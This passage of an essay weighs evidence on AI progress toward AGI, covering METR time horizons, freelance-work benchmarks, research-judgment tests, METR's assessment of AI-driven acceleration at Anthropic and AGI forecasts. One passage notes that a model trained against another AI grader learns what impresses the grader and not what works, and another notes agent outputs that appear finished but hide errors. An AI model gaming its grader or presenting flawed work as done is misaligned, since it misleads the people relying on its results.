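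Long horizons are hard to measure because long tasks are scarce and expensive. The version of the test that METR released in January 2026 had 228 tasks, but only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. The resulting uncertainty is large. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on that version, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes only because METR changed the test. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that by the spring the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, building a better test by timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million.

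The estimates are also biased in both directions. METR (2026) points out that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would finish faster than its testers, so using their times would shorten every task and lower the horizons. But METR leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and counting them would lengthen the tasks. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would add about 25%.

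Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argued in January 2026 that the measure is almost worthless because METR timed a small, unrepresentative sample of people on tasks unlike real ones. METR acknowledges that none of the tasks involves working with other agents, few require the careful use of limited resources, and few punish a single mistake. These are good reasons to distrust the exact number of hours, but weaker reasons to dismiss its growth, because the same biases affect every model and METR has found similar trends in other fields, though at different absolute levels.

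### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a more credible measure of real work, because its tasks are projects that clients paid freelancers to do. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), with 240 projects such as animated videos, architectural drawings, product designs and small computer games. The projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12.

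An AI agent gets the same written brief and files as the freelancer and produces a finished piece of work. Human evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's version and judge, as a reasonable client would, whether it is at least as good, so a video with one broken scene fails. The index is the percentage of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both the company's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which were only about two months old. The early failures included corrupt files and half-finished work, and a rise this large means that AI now avoids such failures on many projects that would take a professional days.

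The index still leaves out a lot of work, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required physical work or a conversation with the client along the way. The brief contains everything the agent needs, which is seldom true inside a company. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of general ability.

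### Judgment without quick feedback

AI does much worse at work where feedback is slow or incomplete than at work where it is quick and clear. A programmer finds out within seconds whether the code runs, but someone who chooses a research project may wait a year to learn whether it was a good choice, and may never know whether another would have been better.

In one test in METR's November update, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But METR rated designs by newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for the best designs a year earlier. Both findings can be true if the bar is a minimum standard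 and a useful evaluation has to be well above it.

In another test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar task in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before release on conceptual arguments that people had already rated. A model can look up what philosophers have said about an argument, but the rating depends on how good the argument is, which no program can check.

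METR also tried to put a price on research ability. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers compete publicly on this task and had already made 82 improvements. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed, mostly on ideas that fail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. AI was cheaper for small improvements, but people became cheaper once the budget passed a threshold of at most $3,300. The person who maintains the competition thought about 70% of the AI's ideas were usable, but many were not very original. These results date from July, and the models released since then are considerably stronger.

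TASTE (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests research judgment directly. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, the model has to pick the one that experts rated higher. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher and 50% for random guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

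The strongest models of the autumn were no better at this than guessing, even though they had improved at nearly everything else. But the test has only 92 pairs, so pure guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 attempts out of 20. The best score in August was barely distinguishable from luck, and a score slightly below 50% is probably bad luck rather than a sign that the model prefers bad proposals. The shortfall from 77% is too large to be luck. The experts' preferences may also be partly a matter of fashion, which a model could fail to share without having worse judgment.

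### Why checkable work comes first

Reinforcement learning would produce much of this pattern by itself, because it depends on a grader that scores each attempt. For a programming problem, the grader can be a set of automatic tests. These tests are cheap, fast and nearly always right, so a company can run millions of attempts and accumulate even tiny improvements.

The choice of a research direction is harder to score than the solution to a programming problem. The results arrive months later, if at all, and depend partly on luck and on what other people did. A company could ask human experts to grade the proposals, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree. It could ask another AI model, but that model has the same weakness as the system in training, which would learn what impresses the grader and not what works.

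Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports this account. It found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress had not sped up on another test, WeirdML V2, and Epoch suggests that recent training had not focused on the conditions it tests. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, which it warns is too little to rule out a change.

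AI improves fastest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, because those tasks are good for training. They are also good for testing, so benchmarks, including METR's, have concentrated on them. When METR's researchers had AI work scored as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

However, how easily a task can be checked does not fully explain how well AI does it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed tasks inside the company without human help. Its figures, and the further ones in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, do not fall steadily as tasks become harder to check.

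| Kind of work at OpenAI | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

The code that runs models for users comes last, far behind communication, even though engineers can test that code and nobody can grade communication automatically. A likely reason is that the code has to fit into an enormous private system with its own history and conventions, while a summary of results needs only the results. Task length probably matters too, since a message is usually quicker to write than a piece of infrastructure. An AI system that could learn a workplace as an employee does would presumably improve most on the tasks in the bottom rows.

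### Reliability

For some jobs, an unreliable AI is still useful. Suppose a project takes a person T hours, checking an AI's attempt takes c hours, and the attempt is good enough with probability p. If the person has to start from scratch after a failed attempt, delegating takes c + (1 − p) × T hours on average, which is less than T whenever p is greater than c ÷ T. For a ten-hour project that takes an hour to check, an AI that succeeds 41.3% of the time reduces the expected time from 10 hours to about 6.9. At the 2025 success rate of 2.5%, delegating would have added 45 minutes on average.

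The calculation fails when the checker cannot recognise a bad result, or when checking takes as long as doing the work. METR notes that some tasks where mistakes matter a lot and are hard to spot need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating. Working out a medical dose is plausibly one such task. TechRadar's summary of OpenAI's findings describes the same problem in research, where assignments that agents appear to have finished can contain errors that take a person a lot of work to correct.

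Testing a model several times on the same questions gives a better measure of its reliability than a single score. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts. The test uses real spreadsheets and reports, and one task is to work out what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. If the questions were equally hard and the errors random, this result would imply about 91% accuracy on each attempt, since 0.91⁵ is roughly 0.625. If the model instead got the same questions wrong every time, its accuracy on each attempt would be only 62.5%.

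Users can remove most random errors by running a model five times and taking the most common answer, but this does not help with questions the model gets wrong every time. GPT-5 gave consistent results on about two thirds of METR's tasks, which suggests that many errors are of the second kind.

### Physical work

Many jobs include physical work, although a system could count as AGI without a body. Robots improved a good deal in 2026, but the evidence is still narrow. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That was a proof of concept with a limited set of movements. At that success rate, a robot handling 500 parts in a shift would cause 20 interruptions.

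General-purpose language models can now control robots as well. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had them attempt ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, which is remarkable for a model built mainly for text and code. But a simulation leaves out much of the friction and clutter of a real room, and a healthy adult would rarely fail at everyday physical tasks two times in five. Physical work is one of the clearest remaining gaps between AI and humans.

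### Ramez Naam's case that the graphs mislead

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam argued that charts like METR's badly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published on tasks their employees gave to AI. Agents reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

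Naam compared these figures with what METR's measure would predict. Because METR had not tested all the latest models, he estimated their 80% horizons from Epoch's general index, on which five points have corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. His estimates were about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times the real figure. METR had expected some difference, since its testers are outsiders and an expert in a field can be up to ten times faster. Naam thinks the difference is now far too large for that to explain.

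Naam's central point is sound, and the organisations he criticises largely agree with it. OpenAI calls people "still central to AI development", and METR warns on its website that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Naam is most interested in how much AI can do to improve AI, and data from real use is also better evidence on that question than a benchmark.

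The size of the discrepancy is less certain, because it depends on the success rate Naam chose. OpenAI reports that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's type of curve to these two numbers gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, like Naam's, but a 50% horizon of more than two hours. METR's highest 50% figure, 27 hours, is about 12 times that, close to the tenfold difference METR had expected. The fit is crude because it uses only two points, and the 27 hours may come from a different model. Still, it suggests that much of Naam's 33-fold difference arises because real-world success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. Short tasks inside a company fail quite often for reasons that have little to do with their length, such as missing background or a vague request.

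The success rate also depends on which tasks employees choose to give AI. They may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would hold the rate down, or keep the tasks they expect AI to fail, which would push it up. METR avoids both problems by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are tidier than real ones.

The Remote Labor Index also counts against the strongest version of Naam's claim. Its projects are real jobs that clients paid for, and people judge the results. If AI could dependably handle only a quarter of an hour of real work, it would be unlikely to match professionals on two in five of these projects, which usually take many hours. The main difference between these projects and the work at OpenAI is that the freelance brief contains everything the worker needs to know. Current AI may therefore be held back mainly by a lack of context, more than by the messiness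 of real life. Researchers working on continual learning are trying to fix this weakness.

METR's number may be more relevant than Naam's figures to someone worried about danger rather than jobs. Breaking into a computer system is a fairly self-contained task with an obvious sign of success. An attacker can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once, so a 50% success rate, or even 5%, is enough. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that AI is about to replace whole research teams, but a much weaker reason not to worry about hacking.

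### A cross-check from the UK government

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, asked experts what still stood between current systems and AI that could automate most mental work, and summarised their answers in *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*. The summary is undated but almost certainly covers the systems of 2025. It describes METR's horizons as doubling every seven months, the rate METR published in March 2025, and reports that people keep an advantage on tasks of more than a few hours. Most of the experts believed that larger language models could eventually lead to AGI, so the list leaves out the objections of people who reject the whole approach.

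Comparing the list with the evidence from late 2026 gives a rough idea of which obstacles have moved.

| Limitation in AISI's study | Evidence from late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Still weak, with slow improvement on designing evaluations and none on TASTE |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Much reduced, with horizons of up to 27 hours on checkable work |
| Complex environments | Mixed: 41.3% on freelance projects, but 35% on OpenAI's tasks of four to eight hours |
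| Reliability | Better, but still too low for work that nobody can check |
| Adaptability, or learning on the job | Largely unsolved |
| Original insight | Overtaken in mathematics, and unclear elsewhere |

AISI's example of a complex environment was a vending machine business that Anthropic had Claude run. The business did not make a profit. Experiments like this are useful because they last for weeks and involve customers, suppliers and unexpected problems, which METR's tasks do not include.

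The entry on original insight is now the most out of date. Most of the experts thought that AI's failure to produce original ideas of scientific value was a major shortcoming, and they complained that AI-written papers recycled old ideas. That complaint does not apply to OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes problem. But a proof can be checked more reliably than almost any other intellectual work, and mathematicians usually start with a question that someone else has already recognised as important, as the AI did with Navier–Stokes. TASTE and METR's tests suggest that choosing the question is the part of research at which AI has improved least.

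## How fast the remaining gap is closing

Most forecasts of AGI extend a trend, such as the growth of METR's time horizon, to the date it reaches some threshold. The arithmetic is simple, but it is much harder to choose the threshold and to judge whether AI's growing part in AI research will speed up the trend before some shortage slows it down.

### From a trend to a date

A quantity that doubles every d months needs

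d × log₂(H ÷ H₀)

months to grow from H₀ to H. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times METR's latest figure of 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. METR's November update gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Its original paper, in 2025, had found about seven.

| Time horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | If it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
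| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

The 2025 paper projected from its own trend that the horizon would reach one month in 2030, and the faster trend would reach that point about three years earlier.

Errors in the starting point matter much less than errors in the doubling time, which applies to every doubling still needed. METR says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. If the true horizon is 13.5 hours instead of 27, every date moves later by one doubling, or 3.6 months. Requiring more reliability also makes the dates later. If the 80% horizon is now between two and a half and seven hours, as results from older models suggest, it trails the 50% horizon by seven to twelve months.

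The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that a month-long task differs from an eight-hour task only in length. METR doubts the second assumption because all its tasks are self-contained, while most jobs that take people months involve working with others. An AI with a three-year horizon might need the usual feedback from a manager to replace a person on a three-year project, or it might need none. METR has no tasks that could distinguish these two cases.

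For the same reason, nobody knows which time horizon would amount to AGI. Horizons also differ between fields. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software, which is a lag of 19 to 24 months at the current doubling time. One could also argue that AGI would have an infinite horizon, since a person can stay in a job indefinitely. In that case the horizon would have to start growing faster than exponentially, and small differences in when and how sharply it does so greatly change the forecast. METR points out that, in one well-known forecasting model, changing this assumption moves the predicted automation of coding from 2028 to 2050.

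The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems by combining many benchmarks into one score. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. At about five points per doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, close to METR's figure. The index is good at ranking models, but a point is not a natural unit like an hour. Its size depends on how Epoch builds the scale, so when someone reports that progress on such an index has doubled, a different scale could have produced a different number.

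### How AI could speed up AI research

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better successors, which build better ones still, with little or no human work. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why one might not follow, even if AI did all the research.

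Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing power. It has risen a great deal. The training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Whether this loop can sustain itself depends on three numbers:

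a + b × c > 1

- a is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements grows when existing algorithms are 1% better, leaving AI's help aside.
- b is the percentage by which that flow grows when AI is 1% more capable.
- c is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms are 1% better.

Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. Then a + bc is 0.8, so algorithms that are 1% better produce only 0.8% more new improvements. Progress continues, but its percentage growth rate falls. If AI became more useful to researchers and b rose to 1.4, the sum would be 1.1, and each gain would make the next one proportionally larger. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found that a is well below 1, because good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. For growth to speed up, the loop through AI has to make up the difference.

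Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and rising, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Over a year with 14 points of progress, 9% per point compounds to a 3.3-fold gain in productivity, and 15% to a sevenfold gain. So in September 2026 they thought the loop was still too weak to sustain itself, though there was a lot of uncertainty in both the data and the model.

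Their threshold is for acceleration without extra staff or computers. Companies keep adding both, so AI progress can speed up well before the loop reaches the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might become much better at improving AI without improving as much at other work. Faster AI research would then bring AGI less close than it seemed to.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

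The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. METR studied the company's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees, but withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

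METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, where scores since October 2025 have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

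Outsiders cannot see some of this progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes Anthropic's unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that anyone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

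METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used for training) did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain, and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. AI mostly helps as an assistant. Staff told METR that fully autonomous work was not yet speeding up research, although METR saw some signs that such work would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised one finding, that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

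In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model gave a much higher estimate, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. If staff had become 12 times as productive while progress had only doubled, something other than their labour would have to be limiting progress. They more likely overestimated their gains, though there may also be such a limit.

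Other evidence supports a smaller gain. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, and METR had doubts even about that. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier Anthropic figure. Taken literally, the figure would mean that AI helped the company as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings, which the author thinks is very unlikely.

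Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the resulting gain in output. Code is only part of research. If it contributed a third of the value, for example, and everything else stayed the same, a standard economic formula would give a doubling of output (8^(1/3) = 2). Kwa's own models all give more than a doubling, assuming today's code is as good and as concise as the old code. Others at METR disagree with him.

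The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative from a report of about 100 pages. McCandlish defends the redactions by saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. But METR has less reason to exaggerate than Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a large acceleration.

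METR lists reasons why the figure could be wrong. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR's *Notes* give an example from March, when software maintainers said they would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look fast by comparison. On the other hand, the pace could rise further as AI takes over more research tasks.

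### What Google and OpenAI report

Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to extra computing power and organisational investment.

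In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* in The News International. He was using the term loosely, for AI that helps to build its successors. Even so, his remark is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the situation changed within weeks. The report is better evidence because it rests on measurements, but nobody outside the company can check those either. If Google's finding is right, a company whose AI writes most of its code will not necessarily see the speed-up that Anthropic did.

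OpenAI's evidence concerns pre-training. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's successive models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. The measure is loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. On the usual definition, a loss of 0.91 means the model gives the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of about 40%, on a geometric average. OpenAI's models began to produce the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 at a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%.

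A difference of a few hundredths in pretraining loss can thus mean a lot. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The standard scaling laws, which relate loss to model size and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

In a footnote, Pachocki attributes OpenAI's acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and in smaller part to automation, though AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. METR, by contrast, thinks AI explains most of Anthropic's speed-up. Both accounts could be right, since the companies differ and a loss on code measures something quite different from an index of finished tasks. Still, OpenAI's explanation is a reason to be careful with the 80%, because when a company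 uses AI everywhere, it is easy to credit AI with gains that came from research begun years earlier.

Mowshowitz reviews a few problems with the curve in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on little data. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the period. And the loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, though models improved greatly over those nearly three years through reasoning and reinforcement learning. So a steep loss curve need not mean that overall progress is seven times faster.

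Pachocki thinks AI could produce an avalanche of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics. Mathematicians can check a proof without running experiments, though, and he concedes that deep learning relies on them more.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly reaches superintelligence. Its forecasts concern three milestones:

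- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using it.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, which is the project's definition of AGI and stricter than matching ordinary people.

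The project's model simulates how fast AI improves as it takes over more of the research. At first it used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, so the forecasters had to choose the horizon at which coding counts as automated. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his requirement, measured at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

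By August the group preferred a different method, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimate how many times faster AI makes programmers, subtract one, and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the speed-up of an Automated Coder at 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting value. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the top of the range in a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, the same calculation gives spring 2029.

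The forecasters also tried basing the date on AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar answers. But revenue can be a misleading measure. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth would speed up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company grew any faster.

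The group revised its forecasts three times in 2026, always towards earlier dates.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

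The dates up to August are medians with wide uncertainty. In August, Eli Lifland still gave a one-in-ten chance that the Automated Coder would not arrive until after October 2070. The November forecast is for a more demanding milestone, so the last revision was larger than the dates suggest. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

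METR's findings at Anthropic were the main reason for the change. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August the group thought progress was at only 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%.

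So the group kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up had happened, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those was February 2027. I would not put much weight on that date. If a model assigns such a low probability to what has already happened, its structure may well be wrong, and discarding the runs that disagree with the evidence does not fix it. Lifland and colleagues offer several explanations for the model's failure but reach no firm conclusion, and they call the analysis preliminary.

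Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One extends the trend in AI's research taste, meaning its judgment about which experiments to run. Another uses Anthropic's estimate of the share of its research and development that Claude leads. The company's own models rated that share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on METR's assessment or on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or if AI causes much less than 80% of its acceleration, most of the dates would be later.

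### Slower forecasts and surveys of experts

Some slower forecasts use much of the same evidence. Thomas Kwa, who calculated the effect of Anthropic's eightfold increase in code output, also built a version of the AI Futures model with only eight parameters. In February 2026 it predicted that AI would do 99% of the work of AI research and development around 2032. Anthropic's evidence came later and would presumably bring that date forward, but the forecast shows how much of the AI Futures group's early date comes from assumptions about a few uncertain quantities.

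Another reason to expect later dates is that the recent speed-up may have been a one-time gain. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster at about the time companies introduced reasoning models and much heavier reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argues that this faster pace cannot continue. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that fiftyfold by moving chips from other work, but once reinforcement learning takes up half the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. The essay predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but still gave a median of three years to AGI.

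METR's November update is evidence against a slowdown in 2026, since the length of task AI can complete was still doubling every 3.6 months. OpenAI's loss curve also weakens the argument for a slowdown, because it measures only pre-training, and more reinforcement learning cannot explain why pre-training progress sped up. The prediction of a slowdown in 2027 is still open, and Ramez Naam, who thinks benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work, offers some support for it. He estimates that the length of task agents completed with 80% success inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply.

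Surveys of researchers give much later dates. The 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues reviewed asked thousands of people who had published AI papers, and their median estimate for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. A survey one year earlier had put the median at 2060. Over the same year, the estimate for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The wording of the question alone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, estimates for definitions of AGI that included robotics had fallen from 50 years away to about five by 2025.

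An expert forecast that moves 13 years in one year was never very firm, and the respondents answered before reasoning models existed. The surveys do have the advantage of including many people whose work and income do not depend on AGI arriving soon, while people who write detailed forecasts tend to be those who already think it is close. Sarma and colleagues consider it meaningful that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. But the people behind these forecasts read the same news and often read each other's work, and there are almost no past AGI forecasts whose outcomes could show who is good at this.

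### What could stall the loop

AI could be excellent at research and still speed it up only modestly if another part of the process stayed slow. Suppose an experiment takes ten days, with six spent on planning, coding and analysis and four on a training run. If AI cut the six days to almost nothing, the experiment would still take four days, so research would go at most 2.5 times as fast. Speeding it up further would require shorter training runs or more of them at once, and both depend on computing power.

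Cunningham and colleagues list several such limits, including good data and the computing power needed to run experiments, run the AI researchers and train the final model. Past progress in algorithms also came while companies were rapidly adding chips, so nobody knows how well it would continue without more of them. Shortages of electricity or capital, or slow economic growth, could restrict the supply of chips. But better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and better algorithms get more work out of the chips a company already has. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the current acceleration.

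METR found no evidence that Anthropic will face a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. This is the strongest evidence against a stall in progress, but METR is not confident in the finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outsiders cannot see which limits METR considered or how close they were.

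Weak judgment could slow the loop too, and it makes a shortage of computing power worse. If a lab has enough chips for 100 experiments a month and one idea in 20 works, it makes five improvements a month. With an AI that proposes thousands of ideas but cannot tell the good ones from the bad, the lab still makes five, because it can still run only 100 experiments. If the AI chose well enough for one idea in ten to work, the lab would make twice as many improvements with the same chips. The results on TASTE and on METR's test of research spending suggest that AI does not yet choose that well.

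AI's judgment may improve, and AI might partly make up for weak judgment by running many small, cheap experiments before a large one. The clearest sign that judgment no longer limits the loop would be an AI finding a major improvement in training that its human colleagues had not thought to look for. OpenAI has reported meaningful design contributions from AI, which are a step in that direction but still well short of it.

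## When a risk that lies ahead calls for action now

Forecasts of AGI now range from next year to mid-century and beyond, so people have to decide what to do about its dangers without knowing when it will arrive. Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was then working for the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known argument for waiting in 2015. In an interview published by Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, he compared working on evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. People in a Martian colony might one day be dying of terrible pollution, but it is "just not productive to work on that right now". In his own written version, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, he adds that nobody has even landed on the planet yet.

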